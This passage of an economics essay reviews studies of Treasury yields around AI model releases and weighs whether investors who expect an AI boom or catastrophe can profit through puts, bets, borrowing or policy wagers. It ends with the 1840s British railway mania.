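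### Releases that brought good news

Averaging over all releases mixes models that made AI progress look faster with models that made it look slower. To separate them, Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will arrive. The system must pass a demanding version of the Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13.

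Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that were good news about the speed of progress. The table gives the p-values corrected for multiple tests.

| Releases | Permutation test, 15 days | Permutation test, 30 days | Time-shift test, 15 days | Time-shift test, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought the forecast date nearer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
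| 13 that moved it further away | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't prove that the groups differ. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, and compared the two rankings. For ten-year TIPS over the short window, the correlation was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. The corrected p-value for all the bonds together was 0.003. This is the best evidence in the paper that yields respond to news about AI. Over the long window, though, the correlations were mostly below 0.25, and the p-value was 0.441.

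The results for the 17 good-news releases hold up fairly well in other checks. OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when investors had other reasons to buy safe bonds. Yields still fell when the researchers left out any one, two or three dates, though some combinations made the result insignificant. The fall at long maturities remained significant when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they drew the false dates only from days with scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings or inflation reports. The estimated effect also had the same direction in 2023, 2024 and 2025 taken separately.

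Yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases, although bad news should raise yields if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and by 0.5 points around the disappointing ones. Investors might care more about whether such AI arrives at all than about the exact year.

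This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The probability was above 95 percent by fall 2023, so later releases could hardly raise it. Nearly all the movement comes from 2022 and 2023, and only two of the 13 disappointing releases were in those years.

### Open-weight models

All four developers in the 2026 study keep their main models closed, so customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. Other developers, such as Meta and DeepSeek, publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the bond study with 23 open-weight and 24 closed models released between late 2022 and 2025.

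The 30-year Treasury yield fell around closed model releases and rose around open-weight ones. In the 15 trading days after a closed release, it was 13 to 18 basis points lower than 15 days before it, relative to its trend (p ≤ 0.01). Around open-weight releases it rose by 11 to 15 basis points (p between 0.04 and 0.08). The difference between the two kinds of release had a p-value below 0.01. This gap was smaller for inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS), at 15 to 18 basis points, partly because inflation expectations rose around open-weight releases and fell around closed ones.

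Across both kinds of release, the average effect was close to zero. The original result was puzzling because if each release in 2023 and 2024 had permanently lowered yields by about 0.1 percentage points, together they would have lowered long-term yields by about 1.5 points, when the average yield was only around 4.25 percent. The total would be much smaller if open-weight releases pushed yields back up.

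But open and closed models use similar technology, so their releases should have similar effects if investors were learning only how fast AI is improving. Björkegren checked other differences between the models, including their quality and how far they trailed the best model of the time. Among open-weight models, he also compared Chinese developers with others. None of these differences explained the pattern. He suggests that investors may care about who will receive the gains from AI, or that open-weight models may lead more companies to borrow and invest. The release dates could also have coincided with unrelated movements in yields.

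The fall in yields around closed releases and the gap between the two groups held up in most of Björkegren's checks, but the rise around open-weight releases was often hard to distinguish from chance. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. This doesn't necessarily contradict Andrews and Farboodi, because he pooled open and closed models for this comparison. When he separated them, good news was associated with a larger fall around closed releases, but the estimates were extremely imprecise.

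### From pessimism to several possible readings

The interpretation of the fall in yields has changed more between versions of Andrews and Farboodi's paper than the measured fall itself. The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), concluded that releases had led investors to expect less growth, a lower risk of extinction, or both. Its abstract added that recent models "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* relayed a similar interpretation to a wider audience.

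The September 2025 version kept the main conclusion but also considered why investors were pessimistic. They might have found AI progress disappointing, or been impressed by it but expected it to be bad for consumption. Around the releases, Metaculus forecasts of when a weaker form of general AI would arrive had shifted to earlier dates, while forecasts for a more demanding form showed no clear change, so disappointment seemed unlikely to be the whole explanation.

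By July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi had moved the model behind the pessimistic reading to an appendix and discussed several other models in which yields can fall when growth expectations rise. They say they can't tell from their data which model is right. They still conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI seems to move the prices of assets that have no direct connection to it.

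The model in the appendix uses forward rates, the rates that investors can lock in today for lending between two future dates. Suppose a bond that makes one payment in ten years yields 4 percent, and one that pays in twenty years yields 5 percent. An investor who sells the first and buys the second earns (1.05²⁰/1.04¹⁰)^(1/10) − 1, or about 6 percent a year, between years ten and twenty. Using rates that far ahead helps to leave out news about the next few years. Apart from growth that has nothing to do with AI, the forward rate over n years is

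f = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²n

As before, ρ is impatience and γ is risk aversion. δ is the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an economy so rich that nobody needs savings. g is AI's expected contribution to growth, and σ is investors' uncertainty about it. The last term increases with n because an error in estimating a permanent growth rate compounds over time. More uncertainty would therefore lower distant forward rates more than nearer ones, while a change in g or δ would shift all forward rates equally.

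Andrews and Farboodi found that TIPS forward rates fell by a similar amount across maturities, 0.098 percentage points per release relative to the average change in the period. If the whole fall came from δ, the average release lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If it all came from growth, γg fell by 0.098 points, so with γ at 2, expected annual consumption growth fell by 0.049 points. The fall could also have come from both.

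These estimates are fragile. The estimated change in δ rose from 0.132 points in the first version to 0.208 points in the second, after the researchers found they had used the wrong sample. The 2026 estimate uses more releases, different bonds and more distant forward rates.

The implied changes are also hard to believe when added up. Over 30 releases, the yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. Since a probability can't fall below zero, investors would have had to start at 2.93 percent a year or more, which is a 59 percent chance over 30 years, unless other news raised it between releases. The 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, which is too low in this model for investors to have believed that. If the yield changes instead reflect expected growth, investors would have lowered the yearly growth they expected by 1.47 percentage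 points, most of the roughly 2 percent that economists usually assume.

Comparing TIPS with ordinary Treasury bonds also gives evidence that extreme outcomes aren't the only cause. If a TIPS and an ordinary bond mature on the same date, a change in δ moves their prices by the same fraction, so the ratio of their prices shouldn't change. But around AI releases, long-maturity ordinary bonds gained value relative to TIPS, which suggests that investors also lowered their long-run inflation forecasts.

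### Safer government finances

Investors might accept lower yields because AI makes the US government more likely to pay its debts without resorting to inflation. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from the idea that a government's debt is worth as much as the future budget surpluses that will repay it. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. According to rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth should have roughly the reverse effect.

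They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of yearly productivity growth would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors fully took this into account. They calculate that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days around 17 releases. On this theory, that fall would correspond to only about 0.013 points of extra yearly growth, whereas in the simple model a fall in yields meant lower growth.

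The 70-basis-point figure is uncertain, and the post's fine print gives 101 for the same case. The calculation also assumes Congress would not spend the extra revenue or return it through tax cuts. Kung, Lustig and Paron point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

Independent evidence suggests that bond investors pay attention to the budget. Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig (2025), in *Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?*, studied yields on days when the Congressional Budget Office published the cost of proposed laws. They found that a lasting increase in the deficit equal to 1 percent of output raised the ten-year yield by 6.75 basis points. At that rate, the yield would fall by 10 basis points only if investors expected deficits to be smaller by about 1.5 percent of output indefinitely. That seems far too large a change for one new AI model to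 cause.

Andrews and Farboodi tested the theory with credit default swaps, contracts that pay if a borrower fails to repay. If AI news made US government debt safer, insuring it should have become cheaper. The price of five-year swaps mostly moved as it did around random dates, although five-year Treasury yields fell. The swaps don't cover losses from inflation, so this is better evidence against a change in default risk than against the whole theory.

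They also looked at the gap between corporate and Treasury yields. If good news made government debt safer but not corporate debt, the gap should have widened after it. Instead, the gap narrowed by an insignificant amount after good news and widened around the disappointing releases. This test isn't decisive, because AI news can also change how risky companies are. Björkegren's results are also hard to reconcile with this explanation, since an open-weight model that speeds up growth should bring in more tax revenue too, yet yields rose around open-weight releases.

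### Richer savers

Yields could also fall because AI makes rich people richer and they save much of the gain. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, gives a formula for this effect. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

R = ρ/(1 + θW)

where W is the wealth of the people who own capital and θ is how strongly they want to hold it. If ρ is 4 percent and θW rises from 0.25 to 1, the interest rate falls from 3.2 to 2 percent. Wages rise in the long run even though workers receive a smaller share of income. On this explanation, falling yields can therefore be good news for nearly everyone.

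In the January 2026 version, the return investors require falls as the AI boom proceeds. In the July version, the interest rate rises during the boom, because companies need money for investment and owners must postpone consumption to provide it. The rate falls only after the economy has built up enough capital. News that a boom is starting should then raise short-term yields and lower only those on distant payments. Contrary to that prediction, Andrews and Farboodi found that TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around the good-news releases. The model also has a single interest rate, so it can't explain why savers would want government bonds in particular.

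Demand for investment can push yields up in actual bond markets too. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect data centers to need large and persistent financing. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reported that this borrowing was one reason Treasury yields were higher in June than at the start of the year. AI could therefore raise yields over a year even if they fell for a few weeks around each release.

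### Shareholders gain while bond buyers expect less

Good news about AI would also lower yields if, as in Maresca's model, it enriched shareholders but made workers fear for their income and buy more safe bonds. This could explain part of Björkegren's contrast. If an open-weight model spreads the gains more widely, fewer people have reason to fear for their income, so demand for safe bonds should rise less. A rise in yields would need another cause, such as more investment.

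If AI releases make shareholders richer, share prices should rise when yields fall. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear rise in either the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares, even around the good-news releases. This is weak evidence against both Maresca's explanation and Caballero's, because share prices vary so much that a gain of one or two percent would be easy to miss, and some of the winners, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were private throughout the period.

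A better test would look at who buys the bonds around releases. If Maresca is right, the buyers should be households that depend on wages, or the pension funds that save for them. Andrews and Farboodi have data only on total trading in Treasury bonds, which was no higher than usual. That doesn't rule out Maresca's explanation, because prices can change without much trading when buyers and sellers revise their views together.

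## Can an investor who expects transformation or catastrophe profit from being right?

Prices reflect a belief only if someone gains by trading on it. Transformative AI could remove that gain, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings after extinction, and investors would have little need for extra money after a boom that made everyone rich. If informed people can't gain by betting on either outcome, calm markets are poor evidence that neither is coming.

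The question also matters to people who fear AI, because critics say their portfolios show they don't believe their own warnings. The best-known is Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes for Marginal Revolution. He asks whether they are "short the market", meaning they hold investments that gain when share prices fall. The accusation is fair only if such investments would leave them better off.

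### Betting on higher interest rates

Chow and colleagues suggested two trades to readers who thought bond investors were wrong about AI. They could borrow cheaply and spend the money now, for example on AI safety research, or they could bet that real interest rates would rise. One way to make the second bet is to short bonds, which means borrowing and selling them, then buying them back for less if yields rise and prices fall. Chow and colleagues estimated that if investors were making this mistake, there was easily $1 trillion to gain in the US Treasury market alone.

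Critics objected that such a bet ties up money until the money is worthless or unneeded. A patient investor would pay nearly $100 today for a machine that will pay $100 on an unknown date, plus interest for the wait. But if the machine pays one day after transformative AI arrives, the payment will be useless to whoever owns it by then, so nobody should buy it the day before it pays. Nobody should buy it a day earlier either, since there will be no one to sell it to, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day back to the present.

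If traders won't make the bet, interest rates will rise only when ordinary people save less. The world's assets are worth at least $500 trillion, so even a billionaire's extra spending would have no visible effect on rates. The critics guessed that tens of millions of people would have to change their saving habits. In that case, long-term interest rates would reflect the views of well-off households more than the forecasts of the best-informed investors.

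But a bond differs from the machine because its owner can sell it on any day, at a price that depends on what other people expect. Hedge funds buy bonds to profit next month or next year, not to collect a payment in 2056. If in 2028 many investors come to expect transformative AI, yields should rise, and a trader who bet in 2026 on higher yields will make money. The trader can profit before AI arrives, as long as other investors change their minds while there is still time to enjoy the money, and respond by saving less. That response isn't certain, since the frightened workers in Maresca's second model save more.

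This reply works well for a boom, because growth would show up in company accounts and official statistics long before people stopped needing money. It works less well for extinction, because people may never agree that it is coming. Astronomers could convince nearly everyone of the date of an asteroid strike, but experts might still disagree about the danger from AI right up to the end. Professional traders also have little to gain from betting early on extinction, since they would die with everyone else if they were right and might lose their jobs if they were wrong.

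The investor's annual return is also lower if the market takes longer to agree. Chow and colleagues calculated that a fund that uses borrowed money to bet against long-term Treasury bonds would gain 162 percent if yields rose by 3 percentage points. If that took ten years, the gain would be about 10 percent a year, close to what ordinary share funds had returned over the previous two decades without requiring investors to be right about interest rates.

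A more basic objection is that bond traders have no view on transformative AI. If almost nobody at a trading firm has estimated the chance of explosive growth or extinction, low yields can't reflect such an estimate. One answer is that a mistake worth $1 trillion gives traders a strong reason to make one. The objection was plausible in January 2023 but is weaker now. In February 2026 investors sold shares after reading a fictional memo about AI and unemployment, and bond investors respond to new AI models if Andrews and Farboodi's results aren't due to chance. Still, traders can react to AI news without having considered extinction.

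### Tyler Cowen's challenge

Cowen originally aimed his question at political pessimists. Marginal Revolution's *But are you short the market?* (2022) quotes his Bloomberg column about people who thought the United States might break apart. He told them to buy some put options on the market each year, without borrowing, until the options paid off. He noted that Argentines who distrust their economy open dollar accounts abroad, and he saw no similar effort among American pessimists.

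By October 2024 Cowen was asking the same of people who fear AI. Many told him that nobody can profit from the apocalypse. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he answered that they can profit if prices fall when other people begin to worry. He argued that someone who expects no fall before the catastrophe is predicting that years of further evidence and argument will persuade no more investors. He asked why anyone should be confident in a view that they expect to remain so unpersuasive. Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) lists ten replies that he considered "first-order wrong", including "But I don't know when the world is going to end!" He recommended repeatedly spending a small percentage of one's wealth on put options.

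The August 2026 version of the argument is the hardest to dismiss because it requires only a small bet. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that are far "out of the money", which pay only if the market falls a long way. The rest of the portfolio can stay in shares. He argues that many bad AI scenarios, and perhaps almost all, include a period of obvious catastrophe, before everyone dies, in which the puts pay well. If the catastrophe never comes, the buyer loses what the puts cost, as with an insurance premium.

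Some people replied that AI would already control all infrastructure before any human began to worry. Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) points out that these people are already worried themselves, and Cowen finds it strange that they expect nobody else to notice the danger as incidents multiply. He adds that buyers don't need ten-year contracts, since they can buy new puts as the old ones expire. If the world does end without warning, someone who paid for puts out of savings will not have consumed any less before then.

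All of this can hold even if markets are inefficient, but it requires a large enough chance of a crash and buyers who would still have a use for the money.

### What the puts are worth

Far out-of-the-money puts can gain enormously in a crash. One investor who bought puts before the 2020 pandemic crash had two positions gain 1,500 and 2,300 percent, but hadn't sold them when the US government announced a $6 trillion stimulus. If a one-year put returns 20 times its cost in a crash and nothing otherwise, the buyer breaks even on average when the chance of a crash that year is 1 in 20, or 5 percent.

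An investor might think AI has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, or about 45 percent over thirty years, and expect half of these catastrophes to follow a crash and half to come without warning. The yearly chance of an AI-related crash is then 1 percent, and if that were the only kind of crash, puts would return an average of only 20 cents per dollar. If other causes add 3 percentage points, the total is 4 percent and the puts return 80 cents per dollar. Even an investor this pessimistic about AI would therefore lose money on average by buying puts, unless they also think ordinary crashes are more likely than assumed here.

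But people buy insurance to have money when they need it most. If a crash cuts the buyer's other wealth by 40 percent, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, a dollar is worth 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as much as usual. Each dollar spent on puts is then worth 20 × 0.04 × 1.67 = $1.33 to the buyer. The table assumes a 3 percent yearly chance of an ordinary crash. Its last column applies to someone with most of their wealth in AI shares.

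| Extra yearly chance of a crash because of AI | Average return per $1 | Benefit per $1 if other wealth falls 40% | Benefit per $1 if other wealth falls 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.60 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 1% | $0.80 | $1.33 | $2.67 |
| 2% | $1.00 | $1.67 | $3.33 |
| 5% | $1.60 | $2.67 | $5.33 |

For an investor who has no fear of AI and would lose 40 percent in a crash, the puts are worth exactly what they cost. One extra percentage point of risk makes them worth buying, even though they still lose money on average, so Cowen is right that fear of AI can justify this kind of insurance. Employees of AI companies who hold a lot of their employer's shares have an even stronger reason to buy it, whether or not they fear extinction.

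But the best amount is small, because each dollar of protection makes a crash less painful, so the next dollar helps less. On these assumptions, the person with the 1 percent extra risk should spend about 1 percent of their wealth on puts each year. If they have $500,000, that is about $5,000, Cowen's lower figure. The benefit is worth less than 0.2 percent of their wealth a year, or under $1,000. An investor can lose as much by choosing a fund with slightly higher fees, so not owning puts is weak evidence that someone is insincere about AI.

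The answer also depends on what the buyer can do with the money. If everyone dies a month after the crash, the extra percentage point adds very little. Some buyers would give their winnings away, and Cowen suggested using them to relieve suffering in Somalia. A buyer who would fund AI safety research must compare a dollar during the crash with a dollar now. If research money is worth half as much by then, because the important decisions have already been made, that buyer needs a 10 percent yearly chance of a crash to break even.

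### A boom, or death without a crash

Tom Chivers, a science journalist, replied to Cowen that his median expectation was an enormous economic boom, with a serious risk that AI kills everyone. If he shorted the market, he would lose money in a boom and be unable to spend his winnings if everyone died. Cowen, who quotes the reply in Marginal Revolution, answers that Chivers could buy puts and hold shares with the rest of his money. The shares would let him profit from a boom, but if he expects only these two outcomes, the puts would not help him in either.

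The disagreement is therefore about the cases in between. A large cyberattack or an engineered disease could frighten investors while markets still work, and the puts would pay. AI companies could also grow richer while humans slowly lose control, and share prices might then rise almost until the end. A crash can also be too slow for yearly puts. If the market falls 15 percent a year for three years, it loses 39 percent in total, but puts that pay only after a 30 percent fall within a year never pay.

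Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) excerpts a model by the blog Model Thinking, in which a high risk of extinction doesn't reduce the share of wealth that people should hold in stocks. With one type of stock, the standard formula for this share is

(μ − r)/(γσ²)

where μ is the expected return on stocks, r is the return on safe bonds, γ is risk aversion and σ is the standard deviation of stock returns. The chance of sudden extinction doesn't appear, because extinction makes stocks and bonds worthless alike. If stocks return 4 percentage points more than bonds, σ is 16 percentage points and γ is 2, the best share is 78 percent, however likely extinction is.

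A crash before extinction does change the result, because it hurts stocks more than bonds. A 1 percent yearly chance that stocks lose half their value lowers their expected return by 0.5 percentage points and makes them riskier. Together, these effects reduce the best share to hold in stocks to about 62 percent. Under the formula, betting against stocks overall would be best only if the yearly chance of such a crash exceeded 8 percent. Cowen doesn't recommend betting against stocks either, and says he is almost as reluctant to do it as the trader Victor Niederhoffer, who thought investors never should.

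Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, argues that people who fear AI and people who are very optimistic about it make the same investment forecast. Both groups expect AI to transform the economy, and the worriers' belief that it might then kill everyone changes their policy views much more than their portfolios. The worriers he knows told him to buy Nvidia shares, which paid off. Some recommended call options on share indexes that pay only if the market rises sharply. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that their view isn't easier to distinguish from optimism.

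Cowen discounts such positions because an investor can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on shares. This is true of Nvidia shares but not of the call options, which expire worthless if the boom doesn't come. Someone who buys the options is risking money on at least half of what they say they believe. The blog Strange Loop Canon argues that AI has to become powerful before it can become deadly, but a bet on Nvidia depends only on whether it becomes powerful.

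Someone who expects both booms and disasters can buy calls and puts together, which is a bet on large price movements in either direction. Suppose a call returns 10 times its cost in a boom, and the buyer estimates a 12 percent chance of a boom each year. Each dollar spent on calls then returns $1.20 on average, and the 20-cent gain covers the average loss on a dollar of puts in the earlier example. Buying both seems to fit what many worriers say better than buying puts alone.

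### The cost of waiting

People who expect a catastrophe sometime in the next twenty years may have to pay for protection for most of that time. At $5,000 a year, they would spend $100,000 over the full twenty years, before interest, which is as much as one year's puts would return in a crash. Funds that bet on volatility, the size of price swings, can be worse. One such fund lost 90 percent of its value in about five years. In the 2020 crash it rose only to its level of about three and a half years earlier, so anyone who had bought it before that earlier date and held on still lost money.

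Short selling also risks large losses, one of the limits to arbitrage. Someone who shorted Nvidia just before Huang's return in November 2026 lost 31.5 percent in one trading day. A short seller who has borrowed heavily may run out of money before being proved right. Climateer Investing's *The Burden of Betting on the Bubble* (2025), a repost from the Milken Institute Review, notes that warnings of a crash can come years too early. It reports that Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against US housing before 2008, bet against AI companies with options, which limit a buyer's loss to the price paid.

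Hedge fund manager Mark Spitznagel, who had himself warned of the worst crash since 1929, told Fortune (2024) that "Cassandras make terrible investors", criticizing people who preach doom and ignore the long-run growth of the US economy. Cowen's plan avoids most of the cost of missing that growth, since the buyer stays invested in shares. Investors who wait for clearer signs of danger usually pay more for protection, because many others want it by then. In autumn 2026, investors bought puts and credit default swaps when AI shares were already falling, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff*.

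A wealthy pessimist could ask a bank for a custom contract. Strange Loop Canon describes a hypothetical swap with no end date, in which the buyer pays regular premiums and collects if a defined AI disaster happens. It would be expensive, the two sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as a disaster, and the bank would have to survive the disaster to pay out. The post began as a defense of Cowen's position, but its author changed his mind about the extreme case, concluding that people who can't tell what will happen or when have very little to bet on.

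### Bets on the end of the world

Bryan Caplan, also an economist at George Mason University, found a way to bet directly on extinction. The optimist pays first, so the pessimist can spend the money before any catastrophe, and the pessimist pays back more if the world survives. Under the published terms (Caplan 2017), Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030.

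The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky differed from a loan. Its real interest rate is 5.5 percent a year, and Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at a real rate of 3 percent, he would have owed $147 on $100 after thirteen years. In that case, the bet was a good deal for him only if he put the chance of extinction above 27 percent. If his alternative was a credit card, the bet might have been a good deal even with no chance of extinction. Yudkowsky wrote that he had proposed it partly as a joke about Caplan's record of winning, and that it didn't necessarily express a strong belief.

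In 2026 Greg Colburn accepted a similar bet. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying him $250 in return for $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until January 1, 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years means a real annual interest rate of more than 19 percent. If Colburn could otherwise borrow at 3 percent, the bet makes sense for him only if he puts the chance of extinction above roughly 44 percent. This implies a much stronger belief than Yudkowsky's bet did, though Colburn received only $250.

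With larger stakes, the optimist would have trouble trusting the pessimist to repay. A pessimist who expects to die has good reason to spend the money and may have nothing left in 2030. The optimist could demand that the pessimist set aside the full repayment in advance, but setting aside $500 to receive $250 would leave the pessimist with less to spend before the expected catastrophe.

A bet on transformation avoids some of these difficulties. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that Karnofsky wins if world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, in any year through 2044. Karnofsky gets $5,000 if he wins, and Caplan gets $1,000 otherwise. Without adjusting for the value of money, Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six.

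The adjustment greatly affects whether Karnofsky's bet is worth taking. Suppose that his income rises and falls with world output, and that the value of a dollar to him is inversely proportional to his income. Ignoring ordinary growth, $5,000 is worth only $1,250 to him after output has quadrupled, but $10,000 after it has halved. If he thinks he could win only through a boom, he needs a 44 percent chance of one to break even. If he thinks he could win only through a collapse, he needs a 9 percent chance. The bet doesn't cover extinction, because it is void if either man dies before it is settled.

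### Borrowing, spending and building shelters

Caplan argues that people who took AI doom seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. How strong this argument is depends on how much risk they expect. A 2 percent yearly chance of extinction lowers the effective interest rate on a loan by about 2 percentage points, because the borrower may never have to repay it, so a credit card that charges 15 percent above inflation is still a terrible deal. But for someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction within four years, the yearly risk is about 16 percent, and even expensive loans start to look attractive.

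Few lenders will make a large loan with no collateral and no payments for fifteen years. Mortgages come closest, but borrowers have to start repaying them right away. A person who borrowed heavily because they expected a catastrophe could also spend decades in debt if it never came.

Spending savings sooner is easier, since it needs no lender and no agreement from other investors. In the kind of model that Model Thinking used, with γ at 1, people should spend a fraction ρ + δ of their wealth each year, where ρ is impatience and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1 percent, a δ of 2 percent raises that fraction from 1 to 3 percent, which is a big change in behavior but still leaves people with most of their savings.

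Some worried people do act this way. Rob Price interviewed several for Business Insider, and *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026) translates his article into Chinese. Some AI researchers had stopped saving for retirement and planned to spend what they had within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said he had less money each year than the year before. Price's examples can't show how common this is, and a commenter on Strange Loop Canon observed that people have always found excuses not to save for retirement.

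Price also describes an AI researcher, under the name Henry, who put the chance that AI would threaten humanity's existence within a few years at 50 percent. Henry gave a third of his income to AI safety charities and planned a shelter against engineered diseases that would cost less than $10,000, including three years of food. For someone with these fears, a shelter may be a better hedge than a put option, because it protects its owner during the catastrophe even if banks and stock exchanges have closed.

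### Betting on policy instead

People who expect AI to kill them could also bet that governments will adopt policies that would make this less likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centers or an agreement between the United States and China. If the policy is adopted, they win the bet and are more likely to live long enough to use the money. If it isn't, they lose money, but they are also less likely to live long enough to need it.

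Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and pays $1 if a moratorium passes. A worried buyer agrees with the market that the chance is 10 percent, so a $100 bet has an average profit of zero. But the buyer expects a 90 percent chance of living to use the money if the moratorium passes and only a 60 percent chance if it fails. Counting only money the buyer lives to use, the average gain is 0.1 × 0.9 × $900 = $81 and the average loss is 0.9 × 0.6 × $100 = $54. This makes the bet attractive even though the buyer has no special knowledge of politics.

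A bet that an AI moratorium will pass is easy to settle, because everyone can see whether a law has passed. The counterparty doesn't have to disagree about extinction and only needs to think the moratorium will fail. But the bet is a poor test of how strongly someone fears AI. The buyer's advantage comes from having a better chance of survival if the moratorium passes than if it fails, so a person who expects to die either way has no reason to bet. A political expert, meanwhile, may bet heavily without fearing AI at all.

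For investors who would donate their winnings to AI safety work, it is unclear which way to bet on AI policy. Their money might add little if a very strong policy passes, and might not help at all if political efforts fail completely. It could matter most if a policy barely passes or barely fails. A large bet that a policy will pass can also make it less likely to pass, because whoever takes the other side has a reason to lobby against it.

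## How well have markets foreseen new technologies and disasters?

People who bet against the market on AI assume that investors can badly misjudge a new technology or a danger. Past cases can test that assumption, but they are hard to judge because a technology company's share price combines forecasts of whether the technology will matter, when it will earn money and which companies will keep that money. Investors correctly predicted in the 1840s that railways would matter and in the 1990s that the internet would, but people who bought the typical share at the top of either boom lost more than half their money.

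### British railways in the 1840s

Gareth Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’*, tracked the shares of British railways that were already running at the start of 1843. An index of these shares rose from 1,000 that January to a peak of 1,718 on August 8, 1845, then fell to 727 by the end of 1850, a loss of 58 percent from the peak, not counting dividends. Over the same period of decline, an index of twenty large companies in other industries fell from 1,152 to 1,042.

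Meanwhile, the railway network grew from 2,441 miles in 1845 to 6,621 in 1850 and 10,433 in 1860, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Yearly revenue rose from £6.1 million to £12.7 million and then to £26.4 million. In 1855 The Economist praised the railways as engineering but added that "commercially, they are great failures".

The new railway lines cost more to build and earned less than promoters had promised. The table uses figures from Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012) for typical new lines and for the East Anglian Railway, an extreme case.

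| | Typical line, promised | Typical line, actual | East Anglian, promised | East Anglian, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost per mile | £20,000 | £30,000–40,000 | £8,786 | £18,342 |
| Yearly revenue per mile | £2,000 | £1,000–1,500 | £1,070 | £687 |
| Yearly revenue per £100 spent | £10 | £2.50–5 | £12.20 | £3.70 |

Shareholders received even less, because the railways had to pay their running costs out of this revenue. Investors at the time considered 5 percent a good return on shares, and many had hoped for 10.

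Odlyzko argues that railway investors in the 1840s could have known better, because reliable figures already showed that there would be too little traffic. Investors ignored the figures partly because of an earlier railway boom in the 1830s. Share prices had collapsed then too, but the lines became profitable within a few years, and the skeptics looked foolish. The most influential critics in the 1840s also chose the wrong argument, warning that so much construction would endanger the rest of the economy when the greater danger to shareholders was a shortage of passengers and freight.

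Campbell disagrees that investors were irrational. For each of 417 weeks, he tested whether railway shares cost more than other shares with similar dividends and risk. They did in 31 to 110 weeks, depending on the method. When he also accounted for later dividend growth, the difference was not statistically significant in any week. Railway dividends did rise at first, from 4.3 percent of shareholders' paid-in capital to 7.2 percent in July 1847, almost two years after share prices peaked. Investors may therefore have foreseen the increase.

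But dividends then fell to 2.9 percent by the end of 1850, which investors who paid August 1845 prices can hardly have expected. The test also excludes new projects, which attracted the wildest speculation, and it could miss moderate overpricing because it has a sample of only about 40 companies a week. The history website Railway Mania blames investors for assuming that a recent improvement in profits would last. This explanation fits both sets of findings, since prices can be reasonable given the next two years of dividends and still be far too high given the next ten.

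Inexperience doesn't explain why investors put too much money into British railways. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, examined lists of people who had promised money to new lines. Women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, accounted for only 1.2 percent of the capital, while merchants accounted for 30.7 percent. Businesspeople and local investors chose projects with higher returns. Experience seems to have helped them judge which railways would do better, but they still invested in an industry that was building too much.

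### The internet in the 1990s

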